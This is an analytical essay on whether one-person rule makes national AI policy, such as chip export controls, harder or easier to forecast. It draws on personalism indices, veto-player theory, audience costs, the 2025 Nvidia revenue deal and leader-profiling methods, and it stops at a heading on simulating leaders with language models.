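# Forecasting national AI policy when one leader decides

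## What personalised decision-making is and what predictability means

A government can change its AI policy over many months or in an afternoon. In the slow process, an agency drafts a new rule on chip exports, other departments and companies comment, lawyers revise the text, and the agency issues a final version with written reasons. The change is fast when the head of government takes a phone call from a foreign president or a chip company's chief executive and changes the policy that same day.

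A *bureaucratic decision* passes through agencies, with drafts, legal review and written reasons. A *personalised decision* is one that the leader settles outside the usual procedure. The difference matters to anyone planning around AI policy, such as a company filling a foreign data centre with American chips or a government considering an AI agreement with a rival, because they want to know whether a policy will still be in place in a year. Observers disagree about how one-person decision-making affects predictability. Some expect a single leader to be erratic, some think one person is easier to read than a committee, and others think institutions and circumstances matter more than who is in charge. Testing any of these views requires a measure of how personal a government is and a clear definition of what counts as predicting its decisions.

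### Measuring personalism in autocracies

*Personalism* is the degree to which one leader, rather than a party, army, cabinet or bureaucracy, controls appointments and policy. *Personalism in Dictatorships*, by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, uses the definition given by the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, which is a dictator's "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power". The test is whether anyone else can block the leader, especially the military high command or the ruling party's executive committee.

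Personalism began as a label for a whole regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, sorted the 280 autocratic regimes they identified for 1946 to 2010 mainly by who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security services: a ruling party, the military as an institution, a royal family, or a narrower group around one dictator. They called the last type personalist and allowed for hybrids. However, a fixed label cannot show a party leader slowly taking over the party. Milan Svolik, quoted by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, also objected that the types measure different things, which makes it hard to establish when a single-party dictatorship has become personalist.

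Geddes, Wright and Frantz therefore built an index that can move from year to year. It rests on eight things that outsiders can observe. Four concern the party and civilian government:

- access to high office depends on personal loyalty to the leader
- the leader created a new support party after taking power
- the leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee
- that committee does not exist, or merely approves the leader's decisions

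The other four concern the armed forces and police:

- the leader personally controls the security apparatus
- the leader promotes loyal officers, or forces officers from other groups to retire
- the leader has set up a paramilitary force, presidential guard or new security service
- the leader imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial

The simplest way to turn these into a score would be to take the share of "yes" answers. Jessica Weeks did that with an earlier set of questions, and according to Escribà-Folch and Timoneda her measure barely moved during a leader's time in office. The newer index uses a two-parameter item response model, a technique that examiners use to estimate a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers. The model assumes that each leader has, in each year, a level of personalism θ that nobody can observe directly. In its usual form, the probability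 of a "yes" on question *j* is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *b* is the level of personalism at which "yes" becomes as likely as "no", and *a* is how sharply the question separates leaders above that level from leaders below it. Each question has its own *a* and *b*. Take invented values of *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 for the question about killing or jailing officers. A leader with θ = 0 would then have a 12 per cent chance of a "yes", and a leader with θ = 2 an 88 per cent chance. Estimation runs the other way, from the recorded answers back to the θ that best accounts for them. Two leaders with the same number of "yes" answers can end up with different scores, because some questions carry more information than others. The published scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a more personal government.

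Average personalism in dictatorships rose between 1946 and 2010. It also tends to rise during a single leader's rule, quickly in the first years and more slowly after about twenty, with control of the security forces usually ahead of control of the party. Some of the rise during a leader's rule may be a selection effect, since leaders who fail to gain control are probably the ones who leave early (half of those in the data had left by about their fifth year). Still, a leader's early record may reflect a less personal government than the one a forecaster is trying to predict.

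Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared six measures that researchers use for personalism in autocracies and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.46, most of them around 0.2. Measures of whether a country is an autocracy correlated much more strongly, at 0.73 to 0.92. The six measures differ even on whether Mao's China was personalist, partly because they cover different things. One counts the posts a ruler holds and the relatives in office, while another covers legal limits on the executive. A result that appears with only one of the measures is therefore weak evidence about one-person rule in general.

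Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, found that personalism varies independently of the usual scales from democracy to autocracy, so the term does not simply mean harsh dictatorship.

### Measuring personalism in democracies

Most of the eight questions make little sense in a democracy, where it is rare for presidents to raise private guards or for generals to bargain over cabinet posts. But democratic leaders do vary in how much control they have over their parties. In *Personalist ruling parties in democracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2021) call a party personalist to the degree that it serves to further its leader's career and the leader has more influence over it than its other senior figures do.

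A companion index, from *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021), covers the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020. It combines ten items, eight of which describe the leader's career before taking office. These cover whether the leader created the party, how long the leader had belonged to it, which local or national posts the leader had held for it, and whether the leader had ever held office as an independent. The other two are expert ratings of how far the party serves a single person's will and how far the government portrays its leader as extraordinary. Length of party membership and having founded the party are the most informative items in the model. In Venezuela, Carlos Andrés Pérez, who belonged to the old party establishment, scores −1.34, Rafael Caldera, who founded a party to carry his 1993 candidacy, scores 1.30, and Hugo Chávez scores 2.55.

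Democracies have become more personalist in recent years. Leaders who founded their own party keep gaining personal power in office, by about 1.2 per cent a year on Frantz and colleagues' estimate, but leaders chosen by an existing party do not.

For forecasting policy, though, this index has a large gap because it deliberately leaves out how leaders treat the legislature, the courts and the opposition. It was designed to test whether personalist leaders go on to damage democracy, and including attacks on courts or the press would have made that test circular. A president who rose through an old party could therefore score low and still decide chip export policy personally. While the upward trend is good evidence about parties, it is only indirect evidence about how leaders make decisions.

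### Where China, Russia, the Gulf and the United States fall

Russia is easy to classify. In 2018 Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright compared several strongmen in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman* and treated Vladimir Putin as a personalist dictator. He had a National Guard loyal to him, ran for re-election without a party, and maintained his support by distributing money through personal relationships.

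The three authors were more hesitant about China. The original series stops in 2010, before Xi Jinping came to power, and treats the country as a party regime. When they applied the eight components to Xi, they found that access to high office depended on loyalty to him and that he largely controlled appointments to the party's executive committee and the security apparatus. But he had risen through the party and had no security force that answered to him alone. They concluded that he had not yet crossed the threshold but was moving towards it.

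Most later judgements go further. Carl Henrik Knutsen, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, sees power in China as concentrated around Xi. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, based on an interview with him, lists China among the personalist dictatorships. Blattman and colleagues write that Xi and Putin have both systematically removed institutional checks. Jadeja's *China's 'Historical Resolution' celebrating Xi Jinping* (2022) reports that by 2017 an index of how far the government presents its leader as exceptional had nearly reached its level under Mao. That index measures propaganda, however, and none of these judgements establishes how much AI policy Xi decides himself.

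The Gulf states count as monarchies, a separate category, because a ruling family formally holds control. *How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, gives Saudi Arabia under the Al Saud as an example of a regime that has outlasted several rulers. The label can mislead a forecaster because a king or crown prince may consult the family a great deal or hardly at all. The Loop's *Autocracies need better adjectives; try using 'rule-compliant'* describes leadership as more institutional in the United Arab Emirates and more personal in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain.

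Under their coding rules, none of these datasets classifies the United States as a personalist regime. Geddes and colleagues count a country as democratic if its leaders gain power through reasonably fair, competitive elections, a vote of an elected assembly, or constitutional succession, regardless of how a president then makes decisions. A country stops counting as a democracy if its government changes the rules to limit competition in later elections, which is why Venezuela under Chávez counts as one only until 2005. Personalist regimes are by definition a subset of autocracies, so the United States has no score on the autocracy index.

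The United States is accurately described as a democracy with personalised decisions. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright named the country under Donald Trump as one of the cases that made observers worry about personalism in democracies. Science Norway also mentions Trump's circle in describing government by a group of friends, although Knutsen expects American elections to continue and points to the free press and civil society as counterweights. Applying a finding about personalist governments, such as one on treaty-keeping, to the United States therefore requires showing that the same mechanism operates there.

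A shortage of *veto players*, the people or bodies whose consent a policy change requires, may be one such mechanism. An index by Witold Henisz counts the branches of government that can veto a change and adjusts for how much their preferences overlap. It distinguishes only roughly between autocracies, because 75 per cent of autocratic observations score zero in the data that Blattman and colleagues use. For AI policy, it makes more sense to count veto players for each decision than for each country, since Congress has to consent to a new statute on AI safety but usually has no say over a single export licence.

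### Stability, predictability and credibility

People who call a government unpredictable often mean that it keeps changing course, or that they no longer believe it. Those are different complaints.

*Stability* means that policy does not change. Its opposite is *reversal*, a change in the direction of a commitment before the commitment's stated or expected end. Adjusting the performance threshold in a chip rule only revises a detail, so it does not count as a reversal. Nor does leaving a rule in force without applying it, which is a failure to carry out the policy.

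*Predictability* means that an informed outsider can foresee changes in policy, whether they are many or few. The Mexico City policy, an American rule that denies aid to foreign organisations that perform or promote abortion, changes often but predictably. Democratic presidents rescinded it in 1993, 2009 and 2021, and Republican presidents restored it in 2001, 2017 and 2025, each time within ten days of taking office. Anyone who knew which party had won the White House could have foreseen each change. A stable policy can still be unpredictable, because a leader who explains nothing may keep it for ten years and then drop it without warning.

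*Credibility* means that others believe the promise. An aid organisation could predict every change in the Mexico City policy, and would therefore not believe an assurance that the current version was permanent. An *audience cost*, the penalty a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public threat or promise, can make a promise believable. If a president has told voters that a rival will never get the best chips, and would lose their support by relenting, the rival has some reason to take the statement seriously.

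Predictability is the easiest of the three to put a number on, because forecasts can be compared with what happened. The usual yardstick is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Suppose a forecaster makes three predictions:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
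| A chip export rule survives the year | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Two leaders sign an AI agreement by June | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A legislature repeals an AI safety law | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The score is 0.41 divided by 3, or about 0.14. Zero would be perfect, and someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would get 0.25.

Beating 0.25 is easy when most policies survive most years. A fairer comparison is with the *base rate*, how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. If governments reverse 2 per cent of some class of rules each year, a forecaster who always says "2 per cent" will score about 0.02 simply because the rules rarely change, without knowing anything about any particular one. The Mexico City policy changed direction in six of the 33 years from 1993 to 2025. A forecaster who knew only that base rate would have said 18 per cent each New Year and scored about 0.15, while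 one who also looked at the last election result would have scored close to zero. The gap between those two scores is a reasonable measure of how much a forecaster could have known beyond the base rate.

### AI commitments and the stages at which they fail

A *commitment* here is a stated course of action that others are meant to rely on. AI policy has three main kinds. Export controls limit who may buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. Safety rules require developers of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability at the time) to test their systems, report on them or hold them back. International agreements range from ratified treaties to a joint statement by two presidents. All three kinds normally pass through the same stages.

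| | Announcement | Legal instrument | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | The leader says that sales will stop or resume | A published regulation or licence condition | Officials grant or refuse licences and check shipments |
| Safety rule | A speech or briefing promises new duties | A statute, regulation or executive order | Developers hand over test results and an agency acts on them |
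| International agreement | Leaders declare a deal at a summit | A signed text and, for a treaty, ratification | Each side changes its conduct and lets the other verify it |

An announcement fails when no legal text follows. The leader may lose interest, or may drop a text officials have already drafted, as with the cancelled US executive order of May 2026. A legal instrument can fail because its exceptions leave little of the announcement intact, a court strikes it down, or a legislature refuses to ratify it. Failures in implementation are harder to see because the text stays in force while licence applications go unanswered or the responsible agency never hires the staff it needs.

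A leader has the most personal control at the announcement, which needs nobody else's consent, and less as more officials become involved. This is also true in autocracies. Geddes and colleagues observe that in dictatorships that grew out of elected parties, local officials may bend decisions from the top to their own benefit or not carry them out. In many dictatorships, an outsider also learns less from the middle stage than in a democracy, because legislative votes often ratify choices that a small group has already made.

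A forecast therefore has to specify which stage it predicts. A president could announce on Monday that the United States will stop selling a chip to China, while the regulations in force on Friday still allow the sales and some of the chips still cross the border a year later. The *follow-through rate*, the share of announced actions that a government carries out, also depends on the stage chosen. A researcher who counts an action as done when the regulation appears will report a higher rate than one who waits for officials to refuse a licence.

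## The view that one-person rule makes policy hard to predict

People who expect one-person rule to produce erratic policy usually point first to the lack of checks on the leader. Nobody else has to agree before a policy changes, and nobody can punish the leader for reversing it. They also argue that officials are afraid to report when a policy is failing, and that a visitor with good access can persuade the leader to change it, as can a foreign government with something unrelated to offer. On this view, even a sensible leader would be hard to predict. A leader deciding alone also loses the benefit of a larger group, where some members' mistakes would cancel out.

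### Few veto players

Tsebelis (2002) argues in *Veto Players* that policy can move only as far as every veto player will accept. He calls the set of policies that could replace the current one the *winset*. The winset is small when there are many veto players, when their views are far apart, and when each is internally united.

Suppose a government limits the power of exported chips on a scale from 0 to 10. The limit is now 5, and everyone prefers a limit closer to their own ideal. A leader who decides alone and wants 8 can set it at 8, then move it to 3 after a change of mind. If a legislature whose members want 6 must also agree, it will accept nothing above 7, so the leader gets 7 at first and can later lower the limit only to 5. If a second chamber that wants 4 must agree too, the limit stays at 5, because no other limit is better for all three.

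Tsebelis argues that many veto players *will* make policy stable, but only that a single one *may* make it unstable, because a lone leader is also free to leave policy unchanged. Tsebelis counts Britain and Greece as having a single veto player, the governing party, and the United States as having many. But the American count applies to legislation, and on export licences a president is close to the lone leader in the example.

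*Institutions and Investors* (MacIntyre 2001) compares how four governments with different numbers of veto players responded to similar pressure during the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. In Indonesia, where only President Suharto's consent was needed, the government postponed large infrastructure projects, tightened credit and closed sixteen banks. Within weeks, Suharto had revived fifteen projects that were on hold or under review, and the central bank was pouring money into failing banks. By the end of 1997, the currency had lost 54 per cent of its pre-crisis value. Thailand, which had many veto players, had the opposite problem and could not act in time. The Philippines fell in between and kept its policy fairly steady.

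Malaysia fits the view less well, because a small group with no outside check reversed policy much as one man did. Its one veto player was the leadership of the ruling party, yet policy swung from expansion to austerity and back as Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad and the finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, pushed for different policies. MacIntyre concedes that four cases cannot strongly demonstrate anything, and a currency collapse is a hard test for any government. The comparison is also about stability, and a shortage of veto players explains why a leader can change course but not why outsiders would fail to predict the change.

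### Weak audience costs

In 2008 Jessica Weeks asked who could punish an autocrat for backing down from a threat. She was challenging most scholars' long-held assumption that democracies could make more believable threats because voters could punish a leader who backed down.

Weeks set out three conditions for audience costs. Some group at home must have the means and the motive to act together against the leader. Its members must think it is worse to make a threat and back down than never to make one. Foreigners must also be able to see that the leader is at risk.

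The hard part of removing a leader is getting officials to act together, because each needs to know that others will join. Weeks compares this to the stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all go after it, and anyone who tries alone catches nothing and would have done better hunting rabbits. A leader who runs the secret police can find out which officials are talking and arrest them. A leader who also controls appointments can fill senior posts with people who would lose power if the leader fell, and so have little reason to act.

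The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had neither protection. The plotters who removed him in 1964 first secured the cooperation of the KGB, the security service, and nearly all top officials kept their jobs afterwards. In North Korea, Kim Il Sung once purged seventeen of the twenty-six members of the Politburo and put relatives in positions of power. Foreign governments could see both situations. Weeks saw no reason to think that autocratic elites mind a humiliating retreat less than voters do, so the second condition should hold in most countries. The third condition fails in new or unstable regimes, where nobody yet knows whether the formal rules for removing a leader will work.

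Testing this is difficult because leaders avoid threats that they would be punished for abandoning. Weeks therefore looked at how the other side responded. If a threat is believable, the target should be less likely to answer with a military move of its own. The data were militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force between states, from 1946 to 1999. Weeks controlled for relative power, distance, alliances and the issue at stake. For a dispute over policy between otherwise average states, the estimates were:

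| Government making the threat | Chance that the target responds militarily |
|---|---|
| Established democracy, single-party regime or dynastic monarchy | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Threats from personalist regimes were about 1.8 times as likely to meet resistance as those from democracies or single-party states. The result held when Weeks excluded high-conflict countries such as the Soviet Union, China, Iraq and the United States. A country's overall democracy score did not explain the differences among autocracies. Threats from dynastic monarchies, where the ruling family can remove the king, were as effective as those from democracies, so the Gulf states need not resemble personalist regimes in this respect.

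Weeks suggests the same logic should apply to peaceful promises, but the test covers only threats of force. It also measures credibility rather than predictability, since a government that resists a personalist leader's threat may have correctly predicted what that leader would do.

Weeks's later paper, *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), examines which autocracies start conflicts. Weeks argues that personalist regimes have no predictable way to restrain or remove an overly belligerent leader, and that the people who rise to lead them tend to be more willing to use force. Weeks found that civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

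Other researchers doubt that audience costs explain the difference between these governments. Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, found that party-dominated regimes fight each other about as often as democracies do, but attributed this to deeper features of their institutions. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates that democracies facing a rival state have roughly the same audience costs as autocracies with legal rules for removing the executive, and gives China as an example of such an autocracy. Voters may allow their leaders more leeway in disputes with a rival. If that carries over to technology, an American president's public vow never to sell China the best chips is weaker evidence of future policy than America's democratic institutions would suggest.

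### Bad news, the last visitor and unrelated favours

The powers that protect a leader from punishment also discourage officials from reporting bad news. An official who knows that smugglers are defeating a chip ban has a reason to keep quiet if the ban was the leader's own idea. The economist Timur Kuran calls this hiding of one's real views preference falsification. The policy looks secure until its failure becomes too large to hide. The leader then drops it suddenly, and outsiders who relied on official statements have no warning.

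It is hard to document officials hiding the truth from a leader, because those who stay silent leave few records. Malaysia offers a partial contrast with Indonesia. In September 1997, as Malaysia's currency and stock market fell, Anwar and Daim Zainuddin, a close ally of Prime Minister Mahathir, both urged Mahathir to adjust his policies. Mahathir needed his party's support to stay in power, and after a party meeting he announced a partial retreat. In MacIntyre's account, Suharto faced no comparable institution, although that alone does not show that Indonesian officials hid the truth from him.

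Critics of one-person rule often say that the leader follows whoever spoke last. Something close to this happened in Indonesia in November 1997, during Suharto's final months in power. The head of the country's chamber of commerce told reporters that Suharto had agreed to rescue struggling companies with about $5 billion from Singapore that was meant to support the currency. This contradicted both Singapore's intentions and the spirit of an agreement with the International Monetary Fund, and the government later denied it. MacIntyre describes a president taking "powerful but conflicting steps" for different constituencies. Anyone forecasting Indonesian policy that month needed to know who had access to Suharto.

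Still, this could have been ordinary lobbying by several groups at once. To show that speaking to a leader last matters, a researcher would need to compare the dates of the leader's meetings, including those that changed nothing, with the dates and direction of later decisions.

A leader who controls many policies can also trade one for another. An agency that licenses chip exports has no authority to exchange a licence for lower tariffs or a supply of minerals, but a president may be able to make that trade. A forecaster of chip policy then has to predict the other terms of the deal too, and a semiconductor expert could miss a change that depended on the supply of magnets.

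### The averaging argument

The most general argument for this view is statistical, and it applies even if the leader is honest, well informed and free of outside pressure. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) compares a country to a fortune divided among investment managers. If the managers are equally good on average, splitting the money among many leaves the expected return unchanged but makes very good and very bad results less likely. A highly centralised state may get a Lee Kuan Yew, whom many credit with Singapore's success, or an Idi Amin, who did Uganda great harm.

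A textbook formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose *n* people each estimate the right policy. Each person's error has variance *v*, and the errors of any two people have correlation *c*. The sum of the errors has variance *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*cv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

v(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

For nine people and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.4*v*/9, or about 0.38*v*, compared with *v* for one person deciding alone. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by about 39 per cent. Most of the benefit depends on the members making different mistakes. With a correlation of zero the variance would be 0.11*v*, and with 0.9 it would be 0.91*v*. For a correlation of *c*, the variance never falls below *cv*, however many people join.

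Appointments are one source of correlation. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, modelled bosses who choose their own successors and subordinates. Their result concerns the quality of the people chosen rather than the averaging of decisions, but it bears on *c*. Suppose a good boss picks a good manager 80 per cent of the time and a bad boss does so 40 per cent of the time. In the long run, two thirds of managers are good under either centralised or decentralised appointments. Two managers are both bad 11 per cent of the time if separate bosses choose them, but 15 per cent of the time if one boss chooses both. The correlation between two people chosen by the same boss is the square of the gap between 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.16. A cabinet picked entirely by one leader therefore offers less protection than its size suggests, even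 before fear makes its members agree.

The data fit the broad prediction. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth varied more among centralised countries and more over time within them, and that some measures of policy did too. *Democracy and Policy Stability* reports that fiscal and trade policies are significantly more stable over time in democracies. But both studies concern how widely a country spreads political power, and neither separates personalist governments from other autocracies.

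The formula also assumes that a group averages its members' views, which real governments rarely do. They vote, bargain, or let one department block another. Tsebelis points out that groups deciding by majority can have preferences that go round in a circle. Imagine three ministries choosing between banning a chip, licensing it case by case and selling it freely:

| Ministry | First choice | Second | Third |
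|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Ban | License | Sell |
| Trade | Sell | Ban | License |
| Foreign affairs | License | Sell | Ban |

Two of the committee's three members prefer a ban to licensing, two prefer licensing to free sale, and two prefer free sale to a ban. The outcome depends on which options come to a vote first, so the committee could be harder to predict than any of its members. Sah adds that coordination takes time and that people distort information as they pass it on.

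A more serious difficulty is that *v* combines differences between leaders with the inconsistency of any one leader. Sah's contrast between Lee and Amin illustrates the first, but is little evidence of whether either man changed his mind from week to week. Suppose that 80 per cent of *v* comes from differences between possible leaders and 20 per cent from one leader's inconsistency. An observer who has learned a particular leader's habits then faces a variance of only 0.2*v*, which is less than the committee's 0.38*v*. This comparison somewhat overstates the leader's relative predictability, because observers can learn a committee's habits too. But the averaging argument is still a much better reason to be unsure about a new leader, or about who comes next, than about someone who has ruled for ten years.

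### The August 2025 chip deal

Several of these mechanisms appear in the criticism of one American decision on AI chips. In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD, two American chip designers, would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, that what could be sold should depend on the effect on Chinese military power but now depended on "political whim and personalist politics", which she called ruinous for export controls. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, warned that the deal made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee".

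Officials replied that easing controls was necessary to get China to loosen its own restrictions on rare earth magnets, which American carmakers and defence firms need. On that account, flexibility gave the president bargaining power, because he could not have offered to lift a control fixed in statute. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual assumption in this field, that governments with fewer veto players adapt more easily but commit less well.

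If this reply is right, Lind is still partly correct, because something other than Chinese military power drove the decision. But the decision was not a whim, since a government short of magnets had an understandable reason to give way. A president who is free to offer a concession is also free to withdraw it, so flexibility is more useful for getting a deal than for persuading the other side that it will last. That flexibility also left observers unsure what to expect next. Analysts who spoke to Gordon saw the revenue deal as a one-off product of the trade talks, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already calling it a model the government could extend to other industries.

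## The view that a single leader is easier to predict

Other observers conclude from decisions like the August 2025 chip deal that personal rule makes forecasting easier, because there is one person to study and what that person wants changes slowly. Someone who had studied how Trump bargains might have foreseen that Nvidia would hand over a share of its revenue in return for licences, while an expert on export law could hardly have done so.

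### One mind to model

To predict a committee's decision, a forecaster has to know what each member wants, who sets the agenda and which members will trade favours. A single leader has one set of preferences, which may last for decades. In 1987 Trump paid for full-page newspaper advertisements calling on America to tax the wealthy allies it defended, about thirty years before he raised tariffs as president.

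Leaders also leave plenty of evidence. In *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, Dyson and Parent (2017) write that "Politicians talk a great deal", and they collected more than a million words from Vladimir Putin alone. They quote the Russia specialists Fiona Hill and Clifford Gaddy, who found nothing secret about Putin's goals because he made a practice of stating them directly.

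A leader's repeated behaviour also helps forecasters. If a president has carried out one in four tariff threats, a forecaster can start at 25 per cent for the next one without a theory of how the president thinks. Analysts have kept tallies of Trump's threats for this purpose.

Leaders rarely decide in isolation, which weakens this view. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) points out that anyone simulating a foreign policy decision has to specify whose views the leader hears and who makes the final choice. If the advisers change often, the forecaster again has to model a group, whose membership may not be public.

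### Neo-royalism

Goddard and Newman (2025) argue in *Further Back to the Future* that small *cliques* are displacing states as the main actors in world politics. A clique is an exclusive network of relatives, loyal officials and business people around a ruler who claims unrestricted authority. Goddard and Newman call the resulting system *neo-royalism* because it resembles the Europe of the Habsburgs and Tudors more than the later system of legally equal states. They count Trump's children, loyalists such as Stephen Miller, and technology investors such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen as members of his clique.

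A ruling clique wants to stay in power, whereas most theories of international politics assume that a government wants security or prosperity for its country. To stay in power, the clique needs money and status, which it collects as tribute in exchange for protection or access. A forecaster therefore asks who in the leader's circle stands to gain money or status.

Goddard and Newman read the 2025 tariffs as giving each country a reason to offer the president something. His advisers planned ninety negotiations in ninety days, and any country that failed to reach a deal faced high tariffs. Qatar's royal family gave an aircraft, and Vietnam's government reportedly bypassed its usual permit rules for a $1.5 billion Trump Organization development. In Goddard and Newman's account, recognition counts as well as money, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, set off a diplomatic crisis by refusing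 to credit Trump with ending a conflict with Pakistan or to support his nomination for the Nobel Peace Prize.

They describe Nvidia's 15 per cent payment as a tithe that made the company more dependent on the president. In the Good Authority podcast interview *The new neo-royalist world order* (2025), they also discuss the approval of large sales of advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as a case where a clique's interests seem to have prevailed over national security.

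A national-interest account also allows for hard bargaining, so the theory is useful to a forecaster only where the two diverge. For AI policy, the differences would look roughly like this:

| Decision | If national interest drives it | If the clique's gains drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries get advanced chips | Reliable allies come first, and military risk sets the limits | Countries that offer money or recognition come first, allied or not |
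| Which companies get exemptions | Those whose products the country needs | Those that pay or have ties to the leader |
| What happens when a foreign partner gets a new ruler | The deal continues if both countries still benefit | The new ruler's circle has to renegotiate it |

The theory would be doubtful if countries that paid tribute got no better terms than countries of similar economic and military weight that did not. A series of decisions that cost the clique money for the sake of security, such as a ban on chip sales to a Gulf state that does business with the president's family, would also count against it. The Nvidia payment is weak evidence either way, because the money went to the government and the officials' explanation about rare earth magnets fits the deal just as well.

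The theory is also too easy to fit to any decision. If the president approves a chip sale, he is rewarding tribute, and if he blocks it, he is holding out for more. Goddard and Newman even interpret apparently arbitrary threats as "regulated injections of distrust" that increase the demand for protection, so erratic behaviour can count as support for the theory. This is the main objection to the view that single leaders are easy to read. Anyone explaining a decision afterwards can pick a motive that fits, which makes the leader look more predictable than he was at the time. Only a forecast recorded beforehand, with a probability and a deadline, can show that an observer understood the leader. Goddard and Newman do not claim to have passed that test and write that "our goal is not prediction".

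They also doubt that the theory fits every strong leader. China did well under the existing international rules, and Xi Jinping has built much of his legitimacy on fighting corruption, which conflicts with openly collecting tribute. Following the money is therefore a less promising way to predict Chinese AI policy than American AI policy.

Other writers think the theory gives American policy too much unity. In *The Throne is Vacant*, Musgrave (2026) accepts that court politics around Trump explains something, but argues that the United States currently has no foreign policy in the usual sense, only officials whose separate efforts do not form a coherent whole. Musgrave also notes that others routinely overrule Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, on chip sales to China. This is a good reason to watch the president's circle rather than the State Department,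 but it is less help in predicting what agencies do once the president has moved on.

The journalist Idrees Kahloon, quoted in Political Wire's *Donald Trump, Foreign-Policy Intellectual* (2026), writes that Trump conducts foreign policy "by id, not ideas". This suggests that a forecaster will learn more from Trump's past behaviour than from his stated beliefs. His decisions could still be predictable, because impulses can be as regular as ideas.

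### Profiling leaders from their words

Political psychologists have tried to identify those beliefs systematically. One method, *operational code analysis*, began with Nathan Leites, who studied Soviet negotiating behaviour for the American government after the Second World War. Alexander George later reorganised it around ten questions about how a leader sees politics and thinks it best to act. In the 1990s researchers led by Stephen Walker began answering those questions by counting the verbs a leader used.

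Software picks out statements in which one party does or says something to another. It records whether the actor is the speaker's own side or someone else, then scores the verb from −3 to +3. Putin's sentence "We are using force against the bandits, not the people" counts as his own side punishing someone, which scores −3. Dyson and Parent found this distribution in Putin's statements about his own side:

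| What the speaker's side does | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes | −3 | 6% |
| Threatens | −2 | 2% |
| Opposes or resists | −1 | 10% |
| Appeals or supports | +1 | 57% |
| Promises benefits | +2 | 9% |
| Rewards | +3 | 17% |

Subtracting the share of hostile verbs from the share of cooperative ones gives a score for the leader's preferred strategy. For Putin, this is 83 minus 18 per cent, or 0.65 (the published figure is 0.66 because the shares are rounded). The same calculation for statements about other people's actions shows how friendly the leader thinks the world is. Another score is the leader's own actions as a share of all actions mentioned, which indicates how much control the leader claims over events.

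Dyson and Parent covered everything Putin said on thirteen foreign policy topics from his first day as acting president to the end of 2016, and compared him with eleven mainstream leaders and five leaders of what they call rogue states:

| | Putin | Mainstream leaders | Rogue-state leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness of the political world | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Cooperativeness of own strategy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
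| Control over events | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

They concluded that Putin's beliefs were largely mainstream, except that he was extremely aggressive towards terrorism and strikingly preoccupied with control. They also concluded that he was an opportunist rather than a strategist.

Five years after Dyson and Parent published this profile, Putin launched the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They had made no forecast about such a war, so the invasion does not prove them wrong, but a reader who relied on the two cooperation scores would have had little warning. The method assumes that leaders' words reflect their thoughts and that their thoughts shape their actions. A leader planning an attack, however, has a strong reason to sound cooperative. Dyson and Parent say that analysts need to combine the scores with other intelligence.

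*Leadership trait analysis*, developed by the political scientist Margaret Hermann, measures personality more than beliefs. It covers seven traits, including distrust of others, need for power, self-confidence and conceptual complexity, which is the tendency to see more than one side of an issue. Software scores complexity by counting words that signal nuance, such as "possibly", and words that signal certainty, such as "absolutely". A leader who used 60 nuance words and 40 certainty words would score 0.60. Researchers compare the score with the average for other leaders because it means little on its own.

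To test either method properly, a researcher would build a profile from a leader's speeches up to a certain date, predict the leader's later decisions, and check whether those predictions beat the base rate. Young and two colleagues (2023) came closer to this than most in *Do Campaign Speeches Predict Foreign Policy?*, which applied both methods to Trump and his policies in the Middle East and North Africa. Campaign speeches come before the policies, so the policies could not have influenced the evidence. But the researchers published after Trump's first term, and knowing what he had done could have influenced what they counted as a match. *Profiling the President*, which also combines the two methods on Trump, acknowledges how hard it is to show that a leader's traits and beliefs have an independent effect on policy.

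More data could help. *Operational Code Analysis and Foreign Policy Roles* introduces scores for American presidents from the early 1800s to the present, so researchers could fit a model to the earlier presidents and test it on the later ones. For now, there is much stronger evidence that these profiles describe how leaders talk than that they predict what leaders will do.

### Simulating leaders with language models

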